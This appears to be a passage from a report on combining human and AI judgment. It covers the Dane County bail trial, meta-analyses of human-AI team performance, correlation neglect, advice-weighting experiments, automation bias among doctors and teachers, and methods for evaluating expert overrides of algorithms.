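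Random assignment should give both groups about the same share of defendants who would appear in court if released. The judge either correctly releases or wrongly jails each of those defendants. So if judges who see the recommendation correctly release 4 more defendants per 100, they must also wrongly jail about 4 fewer. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing how many defendants were wrongly jailed in either group.

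Suppose the judge in the table decided without the AI. In the other group, judges release 72 defendants per 100, of whom 12 miss court and 60 appear. Mistaken releases have fallen by 2 and correct releases have risen by 4, so total errors have fallen by 6 per 100. In general,

change in harm = change in mistaken releases − w × change in correct releases

where w is how bad a needless detention is compared with a mistaken release. With w = 1 the answer is −2 − 4 = −6. The institution can try several values of w to see whether the conclusion depends on it.

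The method also assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This would be false if a judge told a defendant about a high score and the warning made him turn up to court. The method further assumes that seeing the recommendation in one case doesn't change what a judge does in the next. This is harder to guarantee, since a judge may learn what the tool tends to recommend and apply it when the recommendation is hidden, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to make this assumption more credible.

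The AI did not decide alone for any group of defendants, but its recommendation can be calculated for every case. When the judge and the AI agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't show which is more accurate. If the judge released someone the AI would have jailed, the outcome shows which was right. The only outcomes missing from the comparison are those of defendants whom the judge jailed but the AI would have released.

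Suppose the judge in the table released 15 defendants against the AI's advice, and 5 of them missed court. The judge made 5 errors in those 15 cases, and the AI would have made 10. Suppose the judge also jailed 10 defendants whom the AI would have released. If all 10 would have missed court, the AI would have made 10 more errors than the judge, and if all 10 would have appeared, 10 fewer. Over both groups, the AI alone would have made between 5 fewer and 15 more errors per 100 cases. The other half of the experiment can narrow that range. Judges who see a recommendation to release tend to follow it more often, so the court learns what happened to more of those defendants.

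### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age, charges and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with local policy on how much risk to accept, then recommends one of the two options.

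The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests. Judges who did not see the recommendation disagreed with it in 30.1% of cases. Those who did see it disagreed in 24.5%, so seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. In both groups, the judge was more lenient than the tool in about 70% of the disagreements.

Seeing the recommendation did not measurably improve the judges' accuracy. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges, because it would have set cash bail for substantially more people who would have behaved if released, without clearly reducing mistaken releases. Judges alone were clearly better than the tool at preventing missed court dates if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent crime, they were clearly better even if needless bail is only 0.35 times as bad. The researchers varied this weight from 0.01 to 100 and found no value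 at which the tool was clearly better.

An institution that restricted its judges because it assumed the tool was more accurate would have made its decisions worse. In the cases where judges could not see the tool's recommendation, it recommended bail 36.5% of the time, while the judges set bail 25.2% of the time. Only about 5% of defendants were linked to a new violent crime, so a rule of never setting bail would have made fewer errors on that measure than either the judges or the tool. The tool might be repairable, because part of its poor result comes from a threshold that favours bail, which the county could change without altering the risk scores.

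The scores may have been weak too. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results of the trial, which enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Defendants with high scores for missing court were only modestly more likely to miss it than those with low scores. The recommendations did change decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the tool was available and 27% when it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

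Griffin and colleagues also estimate that the judge's bail decision changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. But Ben-Michael and colleagues' accuracy measure counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, including people who would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway. A judge and a tool could both become more accurate by that measure without preventing any more crimes.

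The trial tested a simple scoring tool in one county, and the accuracy analysis used interim data from about 40% of the cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the same facts about each defendant and asked it to decide on bail. Like the scoring tool, it set needless bail more often than the judges and made more errors overall. Llama 3 is far behind current models, and the prompt didn't define when a risk was "too high", so a newer model with a carefully chosen threshold might do much better. Angelova and colleagues' findings on judges' overrides in another city suggest that the result may also differ between courts.

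### What happens across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. In over 95% of the human-AI arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. To compare results across tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the spread of scores. The resulting number is called Hedges' g, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

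People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from fixed options (−0.27). Tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but this was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The arithmetic of overrides supports the same conclusion. An institution whose AI is usually more accurate should start from the −0.54 figure and ask for evidence that its own arrangement is an exception.

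Most of those experiments predate current language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract their results. The run of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). Excluding outlying experiments shrinks the second figure to −0.20. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone.

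Only 171 of the results in the update, about 9%, included a measurement of the AI alone. The rest show whether AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI's own performance. The 171 may not be typical, and because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, it lags behind the newest models. Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though those studies may have differed in other ways too.

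These experiments may also be unfair to people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while without feedback they tended to do worse (g = −0.17). The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

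None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, and the estimates are uncertain, so feedback may not be the cause. But the idea is plausible, because a person who never sees outcomes cannot learn when the AI tends to be wrong. An institution should let people practise with the AI, and show them outcomes where it can, before concluding that human judgment adds nothing. In bail, selective labels limit which outcomes it can show.

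### When advice repeats what a person already knows

Human and AI judgments are easier to combine well when their errors differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than humans or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of error that partly cancelled out. Problems arise when a person doesn't realise that they and the AI are relying on the same evidence.

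*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to 6.5%. If the two flags rest on separate evidence, such as a bedside examination and an analysis of old records, together they raise it to 83.1%.

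Now suppose that both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, and that the doctor and the AI always read it the same way. The second flag then adds no information, and the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will think the probability is 83% and may treat a patient who is very probably healthy. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

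Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI help into two parts: the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus the cost of misusing it. To see how they trade off, suppose the task is to estimate a number, such as next week's demand. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise source has smaller errors. Let b be the precision of general background knowledge, h that of the person's evidence and m that of the AI's. Let λ be the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected squared errors are then

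person alone: 1/(b + h)

AI alone: 1/(b + m)

person with AI: 1/(b + h + m) + 2λm/(b + h + m)²

The last formula assumes that the person weights the AI by its true precision but treats all of the AI's evidence as new. The formula's second term is the penalty for overlap. The table sets b and h to 1, so an estimate from background knowledge alone would have an error of 1.

| AI's precision (m) | Person alone | AI alone | Together, 20% overlap | Together, 67% overlap | Together, 80% overlap |
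|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

With 20% overlap, the person with AI is the most accurate in every row. With 67% overlap, a weak AI makes the person slightly less accurate, an equally accurate AI helps, and a stronger AI would do better alone. With 80% overlap, the person with AI is never the best choice. In general, even a weak AI helps if less than half of its evidence is familiar to the person. If more than half is familiar, the AI helps only if m exceeds (b + h)(2λ − 1).

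A person who knew exactly how their information overlapped with the AI's could never be worse off with the AI, because they could discount whatever they already knew. It may therefore help to show people which facts the AI has used, or to train the AI to predict what people tend to miss. The model is also another reason to distrust benchmark scores. A new version of the AI may score higher because it reads the same X-ray better, which is valuable if the AI works alone but adds little for an expert who already reads X-rays well.

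This is a theory, and Amin and colleagues leave estimating the overlap in real occupations to future work. Real people may also give the AI too little weight, which the formula leaves out. Still, the theory explains how an accurate AI and a competent expert can do worse together than either would alone, even if the expert takes the advice seriously.

### A checklist for the test

- Choose the outcome first. It should be what the institution wants to change, such as crimes prevented, rather than whatever is easiest to record. Whoever sets the goal should also fix the relative cost of each error before seeing the results, since that can decide the winner.
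- Collect enough cases. Even if every outcome is visible, detecting a fall in errors from 20% to 18% takes roughly 6,000 cases in each group for an 80% chance of success. A small trial that finds no difference may simply have missed it.
- Report results for subgroups, including groups of people and kinds of case. In Dane County, the tool's excess of needless bail was particularly large for non-white defendants. If the AI is better only for some recognisable cases, the institution can consider letting it decide just those.
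- Keep checking the mix of cases. New laws, new customers or a new disease can make the test cases unrepresentative.
- Retest when the model changes. Testing a new AI alone is fairly cheap, because the institution can run it on cases from the old trial, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with Llama 3. The person with the new AI needs a fresh trial. Amin and colleagues cite earlier work in which updates that made an AI more accurate could make the team less accurate, because people relied on it too much.

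## Predicting how people will respond to AI advice

An institution usually has to design its arrangement before it can run a full trial, so it needs a reasonable guess at what its staff will do with the AI's advice. Psychologists study this with the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the "judge", estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moves from the first estimate towards the advice:

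weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a shop's buyer expects to sell 200 loaves, the AI forecasts 260, and the buyer settles on 215. The weight of advice is (215 − 200)/(260 − 200) = 0.25. It would have been 0 if the buyer had stayed at 200 and 1 if the buyer had moved to 260.

Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate the buyer and the AI are. Suppose the buyer's forecasts typically miss by 40 loaves, the AI's typically miss by 20, and their errors are unrelated. The best weight on the AI's forecast is then 40²/(40² + 20²) = 0.8.

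| Weight of advice | Typical error of the final forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 loaves |
| 0.25 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 |

Splitting the difference sounds like a fair compromise, but here it gives a larger error than simply accepting the AI's number.

The best weight also depends on whether the buyer and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If p is the person's typical error, a is the AI's, and c is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated), the best weight is

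(p² − cpa) / (p² + a² − 2cpa)

If the buyer and the AI both rely on last month's sales, c might be 0.5. The best weight on the AI's forecast is then 1, because the buyer's forecast adds nothing to it.

Radiologists seem to get both parts of this calculation wrong. In a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own. The radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between the two, the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

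The weight of advice is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, and when the two are close, small changes in the final estimate shift it a lot. A buyer who starts at 200, sees a forecast of 204 and settles on 206 scores 1.5. The measure also doesn't work for yes-or-no decisions such as bail, where researchers can instead count how often people who first disagreed with the AI switch to its answer.

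### Adoption, rejection and adjustment

Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. If every buyer in the example moves halfway to the AI's forecast, the average weight is 0.5 and the typical error is 22 loaves. If half the buyers ignore the AI and the other half copy it, the average weight is still 0.5, but the typical error across all buyers is 32 loaves. Adopting the advice, rejecting it and moving partway towards it have different causes, so a change that corrects one may not affect the others.

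People may adopt advice because they have checked it and agree, which isn't deference. Others may follow it because they are short of time or unsure of themselves. *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* starts from the observation that people accept AI advice more often when they doubt their own judgement. Some may want to pass on responsibility, as Hüholt and Szech suspected of the people who let an AI direct their donation. A longer explanation from the AI might help a doctor who is unsure, but it won't help one who has two minutes per patient or wants to avoid responsibility for the decision.

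People reject AI advice for at least four reasons. They may have lost trust in the AI after it made a mistake, have information it lacks, disagree with its goal, or simply prefer to decide for themselves. A log of overrides looks the same in all four cases. Only having extra information is a reason to expect the override to be more accurate than the AI's recommendation, although someone who disagrees with the goal may be right to override the AI for reasons other than accuracy.

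People who treat the AI as a second opinion adjust their answer partway toward its answer. This habit is sensible if the two opinions are about equally accurate and rest on different evidence, but it is only possible when the answer is a number. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a defendant, someone who half trusts the AI will switch to its answer in some disagreements and not in others. If they have no good way to tell when the AI is right, they will get much less from it than they could.

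### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether people trust algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five experiments in which people chose whether an algorithm's or a human's forecasts would determine their pay. One task was to forecast how well business school applicants would do as students. Before choosing, different groups of participants watched the algorithm, a human, both or neither make forecasts.

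Participants who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it outperform the human. The researchers attributed this to people losing confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake. The term "algorithm aversion" has since come to cover any case in which people use an algorithm's advice less than its accuracy warrants, or less than they would use equivalent advice from a human.

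In their 2019 paper *Algorithm Appreciation*, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore used the judge-advisor experiment, with tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph or predicting a song's place in the charts. Lay participants relied more on the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. This preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

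MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) presents the two papers as opposite sides of a long debate, but they are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and his co-authors found the aversion in people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and her co-authors mostly studied people who hadn't. People can also meet one half of the definition of algorithm aversion without meeting the other. Suppose they give an algorithm a weight of 0.5 and a person 0.3, when the best weight for the algorithm would be 0.8. They prefer the algorithm to the person but still use it too little.

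### Which tasks people will trust to an AI

Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues tried to explain the wider disagreement in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer an AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. To test this, according to MIT Sloan, coders rated each situation in the studies for how capable an AI would seem and how much the situation would seem to need personal treatment. The researchers then compared those ratings with participants' preferences.

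People preferred the AI when both conditions held (Cohen's d = 0.27) and the human when either failed (d = 0.50). Cohen's d measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than one of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and about 36% in the second.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The figures below leave out eight outliers, and the last column gives the range in which the results of about 80% of similar new studies should fall.

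| How capable the AI seems | Need for personal treatment | Average preference for the AI (d) | Expected range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| High | High | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| Low | High | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| Low | Low | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

People may therefore resist even a capable AI if they think their case needs individual attention. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer an AI for tasks like predicting a product's sales and dating a painting. They resist one for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, according to MIT. Of the three decisions this report has followed, stock ordering is the one where people are most likely to prefer an AI. A patient choosing a treatment is likely to want a human, and so is a defendant who thinks their circumstances are unusual.

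The theory also fits the two founding papers fairly well. Predicting where a song will chart doesn't require personal treatment, and an algorithm seems less capable just after it makes a visible mistake. The second explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis doesn't test it, because the coders rated the situation in general and not how a participant's view changed after a mistake.

Qin and his co-authors examined the intuition that people trust machines with analytical tasks and humans with emotional ones. They tested the labels "analytical" and "emotional" together, and also paired each with one of the original ratings. None of the three combinations significantly predicted when people would prefer the AI.

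These findings concern people's preferences, which are an imperfect guide to their decisions. Appreciation was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. Many of the studies asked people how they would feel about an AI judging them, which is weak evidence of how a loan officer will treat an AI's advice on somebody else's loan. The articles in the meta-analysis all appeared by 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

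### Resistance is falling

Attitudes have changed since then. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), by Meike Zehnle, Christian Hildebrand and Ana Valenzuela, combined 440 results from 76,142 people across two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. On average, consumers responded slightly worse to AI (d = −0.21). The difference shrank over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, especially for judgements of the AI's competence. According to an article of the same title from Esade, Valenzuela's business school, it has fallen particularly since 2022. *From Tools to Agents*, a separate meta-analysis of 287 results from more than 119,000 people, also found a small and decreasing reluctance.

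Resistance was smaller on average in more realistic experiments, so an institution that relies on older laboratory studies will probably overestimate it. Resistance was strongest in fields such as transport, law and social welfare, and weakest in business operations.

The meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle et al. found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, while Qin et al. found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms. Both results may be right, since the meta-analyses cover different studies and measure different things, but a designer can't safely use either to predict how a physical form would affect people's responses in a new setting.

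Less resistance is helpful if people have been ignoring accurate advice. But it doesn't mean they have become better at spotting inaccurate advice, and other things equal, someone who trusts an AI more will follow more of its mistakes.

### Averaging by habit

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using much the same weights every time, whether or not they have private information. The researchers call this naive advice weighting. People should instead rely on the algorithm less when they know something it doesn't, and more when they don't.

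Suppose a shop normally sells 200 loaves a day, and the AI forecasts this correctly. The buyer tends to overestimate ordinary demand by 40. On some days there is a street festival, which the buyer knows will add 100 loaves to sales, but the AI's forecast doesn't account for it. The buyer always orders the average of the AI's forecast and their own estimate.

| | AI's forecast | Buyer's own forecast | Average of the two | Actual sales |
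|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 200 | 240 | 220 | 200 |
| Festival day | 200 | 340 | 270 | 300 |

On the ordinary day, the buyer should have accepted the AI's number but instead orders 20 loaves too many. On the festival day, the buyer puts too little weight on their own knowledge and orders 30 too few. The right weight of advice is 1 on ordinary days and about 0.29 on festival days, so no constant weight is right for both. If a manager told the buyer to trust the AI more, the orders would improve on ordinary days and get worse on festival days.

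The buyer could do better by starting from the AI's 200 and adding 100 for the festival. That gives the right answer on both days because it uses the buyer's private information but not their poor estimate of ordinary demand.

The same habit of averaging would produce a bad forecast in Meehl's hip-cast example. Someone who knows about the cast might give the professor a 2% chance of going to the movies, and averaging that with the equation's 84% gives 43%, which is far too high.

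Balakrishnan and her co-authors tested for the averaging habit by asking online participants to forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Averaging raised participants' forecasting errors by 20–61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which facts the algorithm used cut errors by 25%, even though they still couldn't see how it used them. Someone who knows that the AI has no festival calendar can work out that they need to adjust for the festival themselves. In a third experiment, steering participants to depart from the algorithm based only on their private information, instead of averaging, cut errors by 34%.

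*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It compares asking people for a forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust its own forecast for information only they have. In the paper's model, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions because people's judgements contain random error. In the bakery, the buyer would answer +100 for the festival if asked for an adjustment, but 340 if asked for a forecast, which combines the festival's effect with the buyer's error about ordinary days.

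This evidence comes from online participants forecasting demand, and a professional who sees the same kind of exception every month may have learned to treat it separately. An institution can check its own records for the habit of averaging if staff note an estimate before seeing the AI's. If buyers with local news close as large a share of the gap between their first estimate and the AI's number as buyers without it, they are probably averaging the two.

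### Why the same person can look stubborn and gullible

Experts give algorithms too little weight in some studies and follow their errors too readily in others. The same person can make both mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, a person is right in 70%, and their errors are unrelated. In 200 cases, they disagree 68 times. The AI is right in 54 of those disagreements and the person in 14. If the person switches to the AI's answer in a random half of the disagreements, they reject good advice 27 times and follow bad advice 7 times. Their final answers are 80% accurate, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

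Someone might follow AI advice half the time when they disagree with it, whether or not it is correct. A researcher who showed them only correct advice might call their behavior algorithm aversion, while one who showed them only planted errors might call it automation bias. Experiments with planted errors can show whether people catch mistakes, but not whether they rely on the AI too much overall.

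### Doctors with accurate and flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, also published in *NEJM AI*, reports a trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

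Three doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The participating doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

The raw gap of 11.6 points is an average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, scores there fell by about 23 points. Consulting the advice was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in each group did so. If participants who didn't consult it were unaffected, scores among those who did fell by about 33 points in each flawed case.

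However, no group worked without the AI, so part of the gap may be help that the flawed group missed rather than harm from being misled. Even a doctor who weighed the advice perfectly would do better with correct advice than with wrong advice. The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training doesn't make doctors immune to an AI's errors, but it doesn't show that they would have been better off without the AI. The error rate, half of the recommendations, was also much higher than most institutions would accept.

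### Doctors who could have learned that the AI was wrong

In the Pakistani trial, doctors had to spot each error from their own medical knowledge. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would notice from patients' results that an AI was wrong. They ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. Participants chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

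The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Share given the drug: "high" patients | Share given the drug: "low" patients | Rating for "high" patients | Rating for "low" patients | Correct rating for both |
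|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, going without the drug lowered a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. The average doctor withheld it from about 13 of the 30 "low" patients, so six or seven fewer patients recovered.

The doctors' mistake about the labels is partly excusable, because 60 patients were too few to rule out a small difference between the groups. A doctor who gave the drug to 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones could easily see recovery rates that differed by 14 points by chance. The belief that a useless drug worked is harder to excuse. The ratings for "high" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of patients who got the drug recovered. Doctors may have rated the drug by how many treated patients recovered, and overlooked that just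 as many recovered without it.

People who follow a wrong label may also miss the evidence against it. Doctors who gave fewer doses to the "low" patients tended to rate the drug as less effective for them, perhaps because they had seen fewer of those patients recover after taking it. This resembles the selective labels problem, except that the doctors could have fixed it by treating more of these patients.

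Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deference may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. It's also unclear whether they deferred because the labels came from an AI. All the doctors saw labels described as an AI's work, and members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the study that didn't describe the classification as AI-based. Any official-looking label might have the same effect. In the first experiment, the doctors' attitudes to AI and their rating of this AI's reliability didn't significantly predict which patients they treated.

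### The same wrong grade from a colleague and an AI

To isolate the effect of the word "AI", researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its stated source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others that an algorithm had. Some saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. Others saw an exercise with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the proposed grade was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

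| Proposed grade of 5 | Average distance from the fair grade: colleague | Average distance from the fair grade: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when it was labeled as coming from the AI. The raw difference was 0.2 points, or about 14%, and it rose to 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The label made no clear difference to how much they corrected the lenient grade.

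Teachers made most of this error even when the proposed grade came from a colleague instead of an AI. The proposal was 3 points too low, and the list of correct answers made the fair grade easy to work out, yet teachers advised by a colleague still ended up 1.38 points away from it. If nearly all of them erred in the direction of the proposal, this is roughly equivalent to a weight of advice of 0.46 for the colleague and 0.53 for the AI. An institution that replaced the AI with a careless human assistant would therefore still have a serious problem.

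Goulas and colleagues think teachers let the harsh grades stand because harshness made the AI look competent. This explanation is uncertain because teachers, on average, rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's for both kinds of error, and they gave those ratings after grading. The extra deference to the AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to base a policy on.

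The teachers didn't think of themselves as deferential. When asked afterwards how willing they were to let AI grade, they averaged about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. This result and the doctors' attitudes in the drug experiment suggest that a staff survey about trust in AI is a poor way to predict who will catch its mistakes.

### Making a forecast for a new system

A designer can start by looking at the task. If it is impersonal and the AI seems capable, most staff will probably be willing to use the AI from the start. If the answer is a number, many will move their own estimate part of the way toward the AI's, even when they should accept the AI's number completely or set it aside. If the task seems to need individual attention, resistance is more likely, at least from the people the decision affects. Asking a dozen staff to rate a proposed system on capability and need for personal treatment,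 as the coders did, takes little effort.

Expertise protects against misjudging AI advice less than institutions might hope. Professional forecasters and radiologists gave accurate advice too little weight, while doctors and teachers followed bad advice. Designers should expect the same experts to make both mistakes. Experts' advantage is their private information, and averaging their judgment with the AI's wastes part of it.

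The effect of visible errors depends on how soon staff see one. If an AI is right 90% of the time and staff learn the outcome of every case, the chance that someone sees at least one error in their first 20 cases is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. At 99% accuracy, it is 18%. Designers introducing the 90% accurate AI should plan for people to lose faith early, and could warn them how many errors to expect. With the 99% accurate AI, most people will go a long time without seeing a mistake, and may stop looking for mistakes before one occurs.

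People also have to be able to recognise an error. Dietvorst's participants could compare each forecast with what happened, whereas the doctors in the drug experiment had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients. People seem much quicker to turn against an AI for a single obvious error than for a pattern of errors that only statistics would reveal, although none of these experiments compared the two directly.

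People mostly override AI advice when they feel sure of themselves, so their confidence predicts when they will do it. Whether those overrides help depends on whether people are right as often as their confidence implies. Suppose a person who is 95% sure disagrees with an AI that is right 90% of the time, in a yes-or-no decision where their errors are unrelated. The person then has a 68% chance of being right (odds of 19 to 9). But if people who say they are 95% sure are right only 75% of the time, that chance falls to 25% (odds of 3 to 9).

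The AI's stated confidence matters just as much. If a calibrated AI reports only 60% confidence in its answer, the same overconfident person is right in two thirds of the cases where they disagree with it. Designers can therefore predict the value of staff overrides fairly well if they know how often staff are right at each level of confidence. If they know only how confident staff feel, they can predict how many overrides there will be, but not whether they will help.

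Much of the rest is hard to forecast. Even in the group of tasks where Qin's meta-analysis found people most favourable to AI, the expected range for a new study runs from a slight preference for humans to a strong preference for AI. The doctors in the drug experiment also varied widely in the share of "low" patients they treated, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points in both experiments. Hardly any of these experiments lasted longer than one session, so they can't show whether people who defer to AI in their first week will still defer after a year of seeing the results.

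## Measuring whether expert overrides help or hurt

Courts, shops and child protection agencies have years of records showing what happened after their staff overrode an algorithm. Unlike most laboratory experiments on advice, these records cover real decisions by experienced people. But they are easy to misread because staff choose which cases to override.

Suppose an algorithm recommends jailing 100 defendants, 30 of whom would get into trouble if released, by missing court or committing a new crime. A judge reviews the files and releases 50 of the defendants, and 10 of them (20%) get into trouble. Among the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, 14% do. The overridden cases turned out worse than the accepted ones, but the judge still found a group whose risk was a third below the average for those 100. In the court records that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants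 released against the algorithm's advice got into trouble 14.8 percentage points more often than those released on its advice. We would expect such a gap if the algorithm works at all, so it can't show whether the judges chose well.

Raw comparisons can also make overrides look too good. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose risk scores fell near a boundary between two levels of supervision. Parole officers overrode about a quarter of the recommendations. Within three years, police rearrested 55% of the parolees whom officers had moved to stricter supervision, compared with 62% of those for whom officers followed the algorithm. But the officers might have been strict with people who were unlikely to reoffend anyway. To rule this out, the study used the random assignment of parolees to officers, and still found that stricter overrides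 reduced reoffending. More lenient overrides made no significant difference.

Even this doesn't show that the officers picked the right people, because closer supervision might reduce reoffending in anyone. A fair test would compare the results of their choices with the results of giving the same amount of extra supervision to parolees chosen at random, or to those with the highest scores.

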